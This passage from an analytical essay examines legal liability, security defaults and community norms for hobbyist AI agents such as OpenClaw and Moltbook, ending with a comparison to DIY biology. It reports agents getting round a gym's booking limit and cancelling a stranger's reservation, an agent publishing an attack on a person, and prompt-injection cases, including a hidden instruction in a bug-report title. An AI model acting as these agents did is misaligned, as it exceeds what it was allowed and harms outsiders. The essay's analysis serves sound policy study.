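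By April a reasonable operator had grounds for caution. Bloomberg Law had reported Boyd's 500 unwanted messages in early February, and Rathbun's attack followed a week later. Neither agent had broken into anything, but a victim normally has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Andrew also had a warning when the agent told him it had found a way round the gym's booking limit, but he seems to have responded by asking it to do something else for him.

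Andrew could have taken precautions with very little effort. Graham Barlow, a TechRadar writer quoted by The Next Web, now ends every prompt to an agent by telling it to use only the options an ordinary user has and to do nothing irreversible without asking. An instruction like this can fail, as it did for the Meta executive with the emptied inbox, so a framework that waits for approval is safer. Even that works only if the request is clear. If Andrew's phone had shown "Cancel this reservation?" at 8:45 p.m., he could easily have thought the booking was his own, so the message would have to state whose it was.

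The day after the ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and have a person approve and monitor their actions, particularly where other users may be involved (ASD, 2026). The advice came four months too late to set a standard for Andrew, but a court could well hold the next operator to it. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* recommends that companies log what an agent was allowed to do, what it was told and what it did, since the log could be crucial evidence of reasonable care. A hobbyist can do this simply by keeping OpenClaw's transcripts.

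For a hobbyist, reasonable care probably means requiring approval before the agent changes anything that belongs to someone else, reading what it reports, and restricting it at the first sign that it is getting around rules. Andrew read the reports, but his failure to act on the first warning is the weakest part of his position.

A negligence claim against Andrew would still almost certainly fail, because negligence law compensates injury, property damage and some kinds of financial loss, and losing a place in the queue for a pilates class is none of these. If the agent had done the same thing to a specialist clinic's waitlist, the person in first place might have missed treatment and had a substantial claim, even though Andrew's conduct would have been no better or worse.

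### California's AB 316 and the EU AI Act

Some lawmakers have worried that defendants will blame the AI. Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that it autonomously caused the harm. The section has no exception for private individuals.

The California law helps victims less than it may seem to. It creates no new claim, so a victim still has to prove negligence or some other wrong, and it expressly lets defendants bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. In California, Andrew couldn't have defended himself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. He could still have argued most of what people mean when they blame the machine, which is that he had no way of knowing it would do such a thing.

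If he had lived in Europe, the EU AI Act would have put almost no duties on him. The Act calls a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority a "deployer". Article 2(10) exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when they use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity", and Article 3(4) excludes such use from the definition of a deployer. The exemption would have made little difference here, because most deployers' duties, including human oversight, apply to high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and a gym-booking assistant isn't one. The exemption doesn't relieve model providers of their duties. National criminal law and negligence law would also still apply, so a victim could sue.

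The scope of the word "purely" is uncertain. EU data protection law has a similar exemption for purely personal or household activity, and in the *Lindqvist* case of 2003 the EU's Court of Justice refused it to a Swedish woman who had described fellow church volunteers on a public web page. If courts read the AI Act the same way, using an agent to book a gym class would be purely personal, but using one to publish articles about named strangers might not be.

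### Four possible defendants

Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told the ABC that software can't be liable because it isn't a legal person. He said liability could fall on the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model or the operator of the vulnerable system. In his view, much depends on what the user authorised, which risks were reasonably foreseeable, and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce.

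That last condition separates hobbyists from companies. Mallesons' *Agentic AI* expects Australian organisations to be liable in many cases for what their agents do, partly because of consumer law. Consumer law is unlikely to reach a man booking his own exercise class, because he isn't trading. But the gym knows whose account made the bookings, and it could still suspend him under its membership terms without going to court.

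OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, is a less promising target for a claim. He told Information Age that any harness could have done this, and that the latest models from the top laboratories usually refuse. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT, put more blame on the framework because it gives a model tools and multi-step planning "without strong guardrails". An injured stranger might argue that OpenClaw should have required approval by default or given operators more warning. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that vendors might face the second argument. Lawyers cited by PYMNTS warn developers that courts may treat design decisions as evidence of unauthorised access, but they have in mind products built to get past logins and anti-bot measures, whereas OpenClaw is a free, general tool.

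Anthropic has far more money than anyone else on the list, and its model chose the action. The model wrote that the system let it cancel "other people's reservations" and that it had just done so, so the usual excuse that a provider can't tell whether a user has permission is weak here. A monitor could have identified the problem from that message alone, though only after the cancellation. To win, a victim would have to show that Anthropic failed to take reasonable care in training or monitoring the model, and most of the evidence for that is inside the company.

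European law is about to make this easier for some victims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may well cover many hobbyist frameworks. It compensates injury, property damage and lost data, so it wouldn't cover a lost waitlist place.

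The business with the faulty system could have fixed the problem most easily, by adding a single check, and it owed its customers some care with their bookings. Australian privacy law also requires the organisations it covers to take reasonable steps to protect personal information from unauthorised modification. Shafiabady called the fragile infrastructure the "real risk", and said that the AI had only found the flaw faster than a person would. But a flaw in a system doesn't excuse the person who exploits it, and normally means that the system's owner shares the blame.

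On these facts, the stranger's best complaint is probably against the gym, which is easy to find and whose booking system failed them. The gym's best complaint is against Andrew. Neither has much of a case against Steinberger or Anthropic, though that could change if the same model did the same to a thousand waitlists.

### Who should pay for bad luck?

Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, raises an objection on behalf of operators like Andrew. Thousands of people have set up OpenClaw in the same way, with what everyone has so far accepted as reasonable care. Most of their agents will never hurt anybody, but one will. Holding only that agent's operator liable would punish them for an outcome they did no more to cause than the other operators did.

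An operator who took reasonable care isn't liable for negligence, but a court may decide that the care most operators take isn't enough. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that the whole trade had fallen behind. A court could likewise find it negligent to run OpenClaw on its default settings, even if most operators do, and an operator held liable on that basis would have some reason to feel unlucky.

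The reply to Pearson is that the stranger was unlucky too, and only Andrew had chosen to run an agent and stood to get a place in the class from it. If somebody has to bear an unintended loss, it seems fairer to put it on the person who took the risk for their own benefit. This is an argument for strict liability, under which operators pay for the harm their agents do, however careful the operators were. As Herbosch (2025) observes in *Liability for AI Agents*, AI decision-making is inherently imperfect, so wider use will inevitably bring some harm. Under a negligence rule, the victims bear whatever harm remains after everyone has been careful.

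Strict liability also affects how many agents people run, a point that the legal economist Steven Shavell made about risky activities in general. Under a negligence rule, an operator who takes reasonable care can start fifty more agents without expecting to owe anything for the harm they cause. Under strict liability, each additional agent adds to what the operator may have to pay, so the operator has a reason to run only the agents that are worth the risk.

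English law might make an organisation liable for what its AI agent does without new legislation. Technology's Legal Edge's *For your AIs only* (2025) argues that a court could treat the agent like an employee and hold the organisation deploying it vicariously liable, because English courts already extend vicarious liability to relationships "akin to employment". The argument would be harder to make in Australia, where the High Court refused that extension in 2024 in a case about a Catholic priest. It also has a gap, because employers are vicariously liable for wrongs their employees commit, and a program that isn't a legal person can't commit a legal wrong.

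The old common-law rule about animals may be a better model. The keeper of a normally harmless animal became strictly liable once they knew that this particular one was dangerous. Under a similar rule for agents, operators would not be strictly liable the first time an agent caused unexpected harm, but they would be if it happened again. Andrew's agent first misbehaved when it got round the booking limit, so he would have been liable for the waitlist incident if he already knew about that. However, the rule would leave the first victim without compensation, and an agent's behaviour can change as soon as its operator switches models.

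Strict liability for hobbyists also has a practical problem, which is that it would fall mainly on people who let themselves be found. Andrew told the story himself and had the agent report the flaw, while Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous and would have paid nothing. Unless the law also rewards prompt disclosure, strict liability could encourage operators to keep quiet.

### Insurance, and operators who can't pay

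A victim can recover no more from an operator than the operator owns. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem, and it also weakens deterrence. Pearson gives the example of a ten-year-old, who may respond no more to the threat of losing $10 million than to the threat of losing $10,000. *Who's to Blame When AI Agents Screw Up?* quotes a remark that nobody hopes to recover money from a consumer "sitting in their mom's basement". Lawyers therefore go after companies, even when a kid playing with an agent was at fault.

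Insurers have begun to offer companies cover for AI mishaps, but private operators have fewer options. Home insurance often includes some personal liability cover, but typically for injuries and property damage, which an agent that sends messages and fills in forms seldom causes directly. A dedicated policy could be inexpensive. If one hobby agent in a thousand did $2,000 of damage a year, the expected annual cost would be $2 per agent, plus the insurer's expenses. But nobody knows the real rate, and insurers tend to charge more or decline to offer cover when they have no claims history.

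Requiring insurance for agents, as most countries do for cars, would solve the problem of operators who can't pay damages. But police can enforce the rule for cars because cars have number plates, and agents have no plates and no police checking them. A model provider could ask for proof of insurance before opening an account, but that is a lot of paperwork for an agent that costs four cents a day to run, and operators could avoid it by running an open-weight model at home. Pearson explores, as a thought experiment, requiring untraceable agents to hold their own money, which they would lose if they did harm. Agents can't legally own anything today.

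Motor insurance also provides for victims of uninsured or untraced drivers. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates them with money from a levy on insurers. A small surcharge on API use could pay for a similar fund for victims of anonymous or penniless operators. The surcharge wouldn't make anyone more careful, because careful and careless operators would pay the same rate.

Even a fund like that needs claimants who know they have a claim. The agent gave only an account number for the person whose booking it had cancelled, and The Next Web found no sign that anyone had contacted that person. The booking company could match the number to a name.

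## OpenClaw and Moltbook: security defaults and community norms

Victims can sue only after the harm is done, and only if they can find the operator. Hobbyists could prevent some harm themselves, either through the settings of the software they share or through rules they expect one another to follow. OpenClaw's users tried both in the first months of 2026. A small group of developers chose the default settings, and on Moltbook, the social network for agents, the agents could in principle warn one another against bad ideas. Researchers recorded enough to compare the two approaches.

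### What a new installation exposes

OpenClaw lets an agent run commands and edit files from the start, which is much of its appeal. "The only rule is that it has no rules," the security executive Ben Seri says in Goldman's *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (2026). In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, Li, Li and Li (2026) call such agents "insecure by default" because they combine four properties. They read text from strangers, continue tasks without asking, accept add-ons, and often have access to the user's files and passwords. In a prompt injection attack, an instruction hidden in a web page might make a chatbot give a silly answer, but it could make an OpenClaw agent send the user's files to someone. Isolating the agent would limit the damage, but James Wilson, a technology editor, told Krebs on Security (2026) that far too many people install OpenClaw on a personal device without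 isolating it.

Skills, the add-ons that users share, make this worse, because an agent follows a skill's instructions with all the access it already has. The security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. A sponsored article in Cybersecurity Dive describes one that looked normal but delivered a type of Mac malware that steals saved passwords, browser sessions and developers' access keys.

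Operators manage the agent through a control panel in a web browser. By default the panel accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and OpenClaw's documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access. Many operators expose the panel to the open internet instead. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester quoted by Krebs on Security, warned that a stranger who finds a misconfigured panel can read every password and key the agent uses. The stranger can also write to the operator's contacts in the operator's name and read months of private messages, many of them from friends and colleagues who never installed OpenClaw.

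### How many panels were exposed?

Published counts of exposed OpenClaw instances range from about 21,000 to 250,000, mainly because people counted at different times and in different ways. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for web pages with the OpenClaw panel's title and found 21,639 on January 31, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. The rating firm SecurityScorecard published a count on February 9, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* puts that count at 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, so counting by address would have given a figure 29% lower. longform.social reports a later Censys figure and explains that the search engine Shodan finds far fewer because its search matches only machines whose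 responses include the software's name. The highest count comes from a public "watchboard" described in AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*.

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Count | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Censys | 21,639 | Web pages with the panel's title |
| February 9 | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Installations, some sharing an address |
| March 31 | Censys | 63,070 | Responses that matched the software in a dated scan |
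| By late April | Public watchboard | 250,586 | Listed installations, each with an activity status |

The first three figures are consistent with a program that was spreading quickly. The watchboard records whether each installation is active, so its list presumably keeps some that have gone offline. SecurityScorecard's running total may also include offline installations, which would help explain why it passed 135,000 soon after the February report, more than twice what Censys found at the end of March.

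Most of the exposed panels Censys saw in January still required a secret token. SecurityScorecard classed 63% of the installations it found as vulnerable, but its report covered known software flaws as well as bad access settings. O'Reilly's quick search found hundreds of panels that revealed their credentials. Tens of thousands of installations were reachable from the internet, against the documentation's advice, but nobody has a good count of how many a stranger could easily have got into. Attackers were looking for such systems. A decoy computer whose logs the SANS Internet Storm Center published received 52 requests related to OpenClaw and other AI tools between March 10 and April 13.

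### What the developers changed

Steinberger describes the project's response in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on the OpenClaw website. GitHub listed 1,309 security reports between January 10 and April 30. The maintainers published 535. They closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 critical reports. Some of the invalid reports essentially objected to the program's ability to run commands, which is its intended function.

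The developers fixed faults in authentication, sandboxing and the approval of actions. They tightened the lists of who and what may reach the agent, even when ordinary users lost features as a result, and moved functions out of the core program to leave attackers fewer targets. They also began to keep passwords out of prompts and logs. On ClawHub, the public registry of skills, the team closed more than 700 moderation cases in a month. About 460 of these were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic scanner had wrongly flagged.

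This account comes from the founder, who is defending his project. He objects in particular to *Agents of Chaos*, a February study in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He says they disabled the guardrails and presented the results as OpenClaw's default behavior.

OpenClaw had more than 370,000 stars on GitHub by August (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*), so new defaults can reach many people. But most of this security work protects operators from attackers. Steinberger writes that OpenClaw is "built for one trusted person per agent", so the project treats an outsider gaining control as a security bug, but not the trusted person's agent mistreating an outsider.

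*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on a distinction between threats to an agent and threats through it. MJ Rathbun's attack was a threat through the agent, since a perfectly secure copy of OpenClaw could have published the same article. Operators who connect OpenAI's Codex to OpenClaw can now use Codex's Guardian feature, which checks individual actions and so brings OpenClaw closer to holding such an article for approval.

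Requiring users to approve more of the agent's actions would be unpopular. Ma and colleagues used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts in which people described their own use of OpenClaw. The posters' values were mostly met when they wrote about what the agent delivered, but mostly unmet when they wrote about supervising it. Reddit posters aren't a random sample, but a framework that demands much more supervision would probably lose some users. Li and colleagues list 30 similar projects they could switch to, some of which are stricter than OpenClaw and run the agent in a sealed container by design.

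### One website, many private machines

Moltbook opened in late January and looks like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and communities for different topics. An agent can register with a single request to the site. A human then confirms ownership through an email address and a post on X. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 106,916 X accounts linked to agents. The median account had no followers, and 71.1% had neither a picture nor a description. Someone who traced a harmful agent to one of these accounts would usually learn little about its owner.

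Zerhoudi and colleagues found that almost every X account in their study controlled exactly one agent, and they conclude from this that Moltbook had no bot farms. That conclusion seems too strong, because one person can open many X accounts.

Moltbook had unusual power over operators' machines because their agents regularly fetch a checklist from its server. Operators had agreed to this in advance by installing the skill. On February 5, the site changed the check-in interval in the checklist from four hours to 30 minutes. Agents that followed the new version checked in eight times as often, at their operators' expense, without any change by the operators.

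The site could also have added a step telling agents to send it a file. Krebs on Security explains Willison's "lethal trifecta" as access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. Many OpenClaw agents have all three, so whoever controlled the checklist could have tried to steal files from thousands of home computers without breaking into any of them. Some models would have refused, but operators had no other protection unless they had restricted their agents themselves.

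### The breach and the sale to Meta

In Moltbook's first days, anyone on the internet could have posted as any agent on the site. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the security company's researchers, browsing as normal visitors, found within minutes a key that opened the site's whole database. The site lacked the access rules that normally make such a key harmless. The database held login tokens for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which included working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI API keys.

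A stranger could also have edited any post, planting instructions that thousands of agents would read. Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of January 31. Moltbook's first fix protected the most sensitive data but left posts open to editing, and its last fix came a little over three hours after Wiz's first message. Moltbook's creator, Matt Schlicht, had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

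The database listed only 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per owner. Wiz's Gal Nagli concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Zerhoudi and colleagues found only about 121,000 agents that posted over 40 days, so most of the 1.5 million probably never posted.

On March 10, Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed price. It also hired Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr (Associated Press, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) suggests that Meta wanted the site's "always-on directory" for connecting agents. Meta presumably acquired the checklist too, in which case agents that had taken instructions from a hobby project now took them from Meta. An operator who missed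 the news would have had no reason to notice the change.

### Did the agents keep one another in line?

The most hopeful evidence comes from *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026), which analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents. Manik and Wang found words that urge action in 7,173 posts (18.4%), then searched the comments for warnings such as "unsafe" or "don't do this". Warnings made up a larger share of replies to those posts than of replies to other posts, which they interpret as agents beginning to regulate one another.

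The evidence for this is thin. The action words include "do", "use" and "should", so a post recommending a password manager counts as much as one advising agents to delete a folder. The 18.4% measures how often agents gave advice of any kind, and the share of dangerous advice must be lower. Manik and Wang show the difference in warnings in a chart but don't state the rates. They report that most comments were neither warnings nor endorsements, and that endorsements outnumbered warnings overall. The sample has only one comment for every seven posts, and nobody knows whether any agent followed the advice. Security posts may also contain more instructions and attract more comments with the word "unsafe", even if no agent is objecting to anything.

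Norms also need members who stay around and respond to one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues found little of either in 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. Of the agents whose posts drew comments, 91.4% never commented in their own thread, and in 85.6% of threads no comment ever got a reply. Only 3.3% of the links between agents ran in both directions, compared with 22% to 60% on human networks. The median first comment arrived after 55 seconds, and comments shared very few words with the posts they answered. Posts in the chess community were about subjects other than chess. Among agents that had acted at least five times, 92.7% became inactive before the 40 days were over, so a bad reputation would have had no effect on most of them.

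Open disagreement was almost absent. A classifier trained on human debates found conflict in 0.01% of the relations between messages, which is hard to reconcile with a community that polices itself. Manik and Wang's keyword search may have counted comments that agreed something was unsafe. Agents could also have voted against harmful content, but the ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identifies 74 classes of malicious activity on the site, so there was plenty to object to. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reviews this research and calls the agents' enforcement of norms inconsistent, which seems roughly accurate but slightly too favorable.

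### How much of it was human?

The 54.8% figure in *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) is a share of the 9,838 agents that posted at least five times in two weeks. The claim that humans were behind 54% of Moltbook's activity, which came up in the argument over MJ Rathbun, misstates this result by treating it as a share of activity.

Li reasoned that an agent on a timer posts at regular intervals, while human intervention makes the gaps irregular. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Gaps of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours give a score of about 0.1, while gaps of 6 minutes, 12 minutes and 12 hours give a score well above 1. Li classified agents scoring above 1 as human-influenced (54.8%), those below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%), and the rest as unclear (29.9%).

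But software can be irregular too. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 100 of the busiest agents and found that 99 acted irregularly, though they were plainly automated, including one with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Interruptions also distort the score. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours during the two weeks Li studied. If that outage counted as one of its gaps, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours would score just over 1 and be classified as human-influenced.

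Li uses the shutdown to test the method. Every agent had to log in again afterwards, so those with attentive owners should have returned first, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours did have irregular timing. But Li also reports that regular posters were unusually common over the next three days and says this is because they needed no human to reconnect them, which contradicts the first explanation.

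Li's other evidence of human involvement is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the first part of the study, nearly all of them on February 5. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. That looks like one person with a script, or a few people working together. None of the six themes that made Moltbook famous, including a lobster religion and manifestos against humanity, began with an agent that Li could class as autonomous. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from wording in Moltbook's own skill file. People clearly shaped much of the activity on Moltbook, but no one has a reliable estimate of how much.

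### What the public learned, and who paid for it

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Goldman it was good that OpenClaw happened at the hobbyist level first, because people would learn a great deal from it before large companies tried such agents. This is the best argument for leaving hobbyists alone, and the evidence partly supports it. Within months, outsiders had found hundreds of flaws in OpenClaw, and developers of other frameworks could read about them. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 public snapshots in a web archive to reconstruct changes to Moltbook's instructions, which outsiders would struggle to do for a company's private agents.

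Researchers have also collected data from Moltbook. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) list six datasets, including their own, which contains 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments. They used it to test the concern that text written by agents will make future models worse. Training a model on Moltbook posts lowered its score on a truthfulness test from 36.6% to as low as 18.7%. Training on the same amount of Reddit text lowered it to about 21%, so most of the drop seems to come from training on forum posts of any kind. They conclude that Moltbook was probably closer to a "harmless slopocalypse" than to a disaster, though they still see some unlikely but serious risks.

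The objection is that some of the harm fell on people who had never agreed to take part. Krebs on Security describes an attack on users of Cline, an AI coding assistant. The attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report, which an AI system at Cline read and followed. After exploiting several more weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official update, which installed OpenClaw with full access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. The attacker and Cline's weak checks were mainly to blame, but OpenClaw was convenient for the attacker because it is free and can control a whole computer.

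The datasets can also expose secrets. Brach and colleagues found that agents had posted API keys, passwords and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets. The researchers masked those they could find before releasing their dataset, but at least two of the other datasets contain the posts as captured, so a secret may remain there after its owner deletes it.

Little of this knowledge depended on careless settings. Studying how agents talk did not require thousands of exposed panels, and Moltbook's data would have been as useful with a secure database. Shea-Blymyer's argument is a good reason to let hobbyists experiment in public and share the results, but it doesn't justify leaving the panels open or letting agents contact strangers without approval.

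### Whether defaults or norms did more

Moltbook changed its rules several times while Zerhoudi and colleagues were collecting data, which allows a rough comparison. The table gives averages for about a week before and after each change, except in the last two rows, which have only four days of data after the change.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 8 | Limits on a new agent's first day | Actions per new agent | 32.9 | 4.0 |
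| February 14 | Written ban on crypto promotion in the main community | Crypto share of its posts | 40.5% | 35.7% |
| February 25 | Puzzle to solve before a post appears | Posts flagged as spam | 8.3% | 15.6% |
| About March 1 | Checklist says not to post merely because time has passed | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |
| About March 1 | Checklist says to upvote what the agent enjoys | Comments with an upvote | 4.4% | 4.8% |

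Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits work and that agents ignore advice until it becomes a step in their checklist. The first-day limits fit the first claim well, although new agents still averaged 3.6 posts against a limit of three, so enforcement can't have been perfect. The evidence for checklist steps is more mixed. Daily posts halved, but the new upvoting step had hardly any effect, and a new step prioritizing replies to comments on an agent's own posts had no effect within four days.

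The written ban had some success at first. Crypto's share of posts in the main community had fallen to about 15% by late February, but it jumped to 53% after February 25, when the site loosened its rules on following other agents. Spam nearly doubled after Moltbook introduced the puzzle, a technical control. None of these changes had a comparison group, and waves of new agents kept arriving, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

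OpenClaw's documentation advised operators to use a tunnel to reach their control panels, but by the end of January more than 21,000 panels were on the open internet. Most of them still required a token, because that requirement was built into the software. The token therefore protected many operators who hadn't read or followed the advice.

Safer defaults therefore did more than stated norms, both in the software and on the forum. They worked best where a program enforced them, as with the token and the first-day limits, and less reliably where a model had to read and follow a rule. An operator who wants an agent to harass people can switch off even an enforced default. But such a default would still have helped with an operator like MJ Rathbun's, who doesn't seem to have wanted a fight and mostly wanted the agent to act without asking.

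## Codes of ethics and community labs in DIY biology

Stated norms did little on Moltbook, but the site was only weeks old and most of its members were programs. Amateur biologists have had much longer to make norms work. Since the 2000s, people practicing DIY biology have been growing bacteria and altering genes in garages and rented rooms, and in the United States they have mostly supervised one another. No publicly known outbreak has come from the hobby. Anyone who wants agent hobbyists to govern themselves could reasonably cite that record, so it matters how the biologists achieved it and how much their norms contributed.

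### Two codes of ethics

On May 24, 2008, about 25 people met in the back room of a pub in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to discuss whether molecular biology could become a hobby. They included graduate students, software engineers, a few professors and a teenager who had come with his father, according to *About DIYbio.org*, a history on the movement's own website. Jason Bobe and Mac Cowell founded the organisation DIYbio.org that year. *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) reports that biotech companies that shrank after the 2008 recession were selling used equipment on eBay at prices amateurs could afford.

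In April 2009, iGEM, a student competition in genetic engineering, stopped admitting amateur teams over safety liability, because it had no framework for teams working outside institutional labs. This pushed the group toward rules, since amateurs who wanted to take part in such events now had to show that they were safe. They organised a safety working group. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* quotes Bobe explaining that DIYbio.org existed partly to think through issues "beyond the scope of any one amateur", such as safety.

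The government let them do so. George Church, a Harvard biologist, had proposed licences for amateurs who engineer organisms, but others warned that more oversight would drive people to work in secret. Bobe testified before the presidential bioethics commission in September 2010. That December the commission recommended no new regulations and asked officials to watch developments with "prudent vigilance".

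The DIY biology movement wrote its codes of ethics in 2011. Delegates from Denmark, England, France, Germany and Ireland met at the London School of Economics in May, and members of six North American groups met in San Francisco in July. Both texts are on DIYbio.org's *Code of Ethics* page. They share the principles of open access to biotechnology, transparency, education, safe practices and peaceful purposes. The North American code adds respect for the environment and a line in praise of tinkering. The European code adds five principles, including modesty ("Know you don't know everything"), honest answers to others' concerns, and accountability for one's actions.

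Both codes are short enough to fit on a postcard. The safety principle in both is only "Adopt safe practices", with no list of practices and no penalty for ignoring them. Nobody has formally revised either code since 2011, although CRISPR, which made gene editing cheap and fairly easy, arrived in 2012.

Not every amateur accepted even this much caution. Erikainen's *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* (2022) describes the *Biopunk Manifesto*, which the programmer Meredith Patterson presented in 2010. Patterson wanted "biopunks" to take responsibility for their research, but she rejected the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back when risks are uncertain. She saw it as a paternalistic way to silence researchers.

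DIYbio.org's *Safety* page compares the movement with older hobbies that have ethical codes and shared norms, and lists ham radio first. That example weakens the case for relying on norms alone, because radio amateurs normally must pass an exam and get a government licence before transmitting. The licence gives them a call sign that identifies them on air.

### The FBI and the biosafety experts

Amateurs had some reason to be nervous about the authorities. In 2004 FBI agents searched the home of Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo who kept harmless bacteria for an exhibition, and prosecutors pursued him until a judge dismissed the case in 2008. The FBI then tried a friendlier approach, working with the American Association for the Advancement of Science to reach amateur biologists before anything went wrong.

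At conferences in 2011 and 2012, FBI representatives and prominent amateurs briefed each other on their work and concerns. Grushkin and colleagues report that these meetings built relationships between individual agents and lab members. Amateurs would know whom to call if they saw something suspicious, and agents would know enough to recognise a false alarm when they received a tip. The arrangement asks hobbyists to report on one another to the police, which some will dislike, but it gave them someone in government who understood the hobby.

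In January 2013, DIYbio.org and the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, opened a free service called Ask a Biosafety Expert, with money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Amateurs could submit ordinary safety questions, and volunteer biosafety professionals would answer them. The service gave people working outside an institution the kind of advice a student could get from a university's biosafety officer. It ran for several years and then stopped.

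During the COVID-19 pandemic, volunteers in an online network called Just One Giant Lab set up a biosafety board and published fifteen pages of guidelines within a month. The guidelines prohibited testing on people or animals without approval. The members disagreed about whether the board should only advise or should have the power to forbid a project.

### How a community lab supervises its members

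The codes matter less in practice than the community labs, which are shared workshops that charge a monthly fee (about $85 to $100 in 2013). At Genspace in Brooklyn, directors evaluate every new member and project for safety. If they lack the expertise, they ask an outside board of academics, officials and industry professionals, which Genspace recruited in December 2011, according to The Scientist's *DIYbio low risk high potential*. BioCurious, in Silicon Valley, requires everyone who works in its wet lab, including people with doctorates, to take a safety orientation. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) reports that members who want to use an organism that isn't on the lab's approved list must apply to a safety committee, which can change or reject the experiment.

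Directors at most labs also approve the biological materials that members buy, bring in or take out. Most labs don't allow animal experiments and work only at biosafety level 1, which covers organisms that don't cause disease and that people can handle on an open bench.

This is fairly strong oversight for a hobby, and it does well on two of the questions that apply to agents. Other members can see what someone is doing as they do it, and a director can stop it by refusing a delivery or ending a membership. The third question, who answers for harm, has a less certain answer. A victim could find the lab and its directors, but the lab may have little money.

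Very little of this depends on whether members have read a code of ethics. Directors control who enters the lab, what is kept in the freezer and what is ordered. In the terms used for OpenClaw, a community lab has safe defaults that somebody enforces, so crediting its record to norms alone would be misleading.

The supervision has gaps. In the Wilson Center's 2013 survey, 38% of respondents worked in more than one place, and some carried parts of their experiments between labs. Eight of 212 respondents disposed of waste at university labs, possibly without permission. Supervision also takes time that volunteers may not have. Organisers in Britain, Canada and Germany told Eireiner (*Make your own laboratory*, 2025) that each newcomer needs a lot of individual training. British organisers were particularly short of qualified people to provide it.

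### What the surveys found

Most claims about how DIY biologists behave come from the Wilson Center's survey. Grushkin and colleagues ran it online from January to March 2013 and received 359 responses, 82% of them from the United States. Of those who said where they worked, only 8% worked exclusively at home. In the previous two years, 45% had added a gene to bacteria and 13% had synthesised a gene. About 6% had worked at biosafety level 2, mostly with human cells. On a five-point scale from complete privacy to complete transparency, 73% chose one of the two most transparent answers.

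Respondents were less hostile to regulation than outsiders assumed. Three-quarters wanted no additional government oversight at the time, but 43% thought there should be some in the future. Some thought amateurs should follow the same rules as professional labs, and others preferred to regulate organisms and equipment instead of people.

The survey describes the sociable part of the movement, because people who work alone, distrust officials or break rules are the least likely to fill in a questionnaire from a Washington institute. The answers about safety are self-reported, and many people skipped questions (only 210 answered the one about biosafety levels). Daniel Grushkin, the lead author, also co-founded Genspace, the lab that the report uses as an example of good practice. These limits do not make the figures wrong.

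A later survey found a much larger share of people working at home. Eireiner's *Extra-institutional science* (2025) reports that of 107 people who gave their place of work in 2021, 53% used a community lab and 50% a private home lab. In the 2013 survey, 26% worked at home, either exclusively or in addition to other places. Both samples are small, they differ in composition, and the pandemic had closed many labs in 2021, so the real change may be smaller. Still, the claim that nearly all amateurs work beside someone who would notice a problem is based on 13-year-old data.

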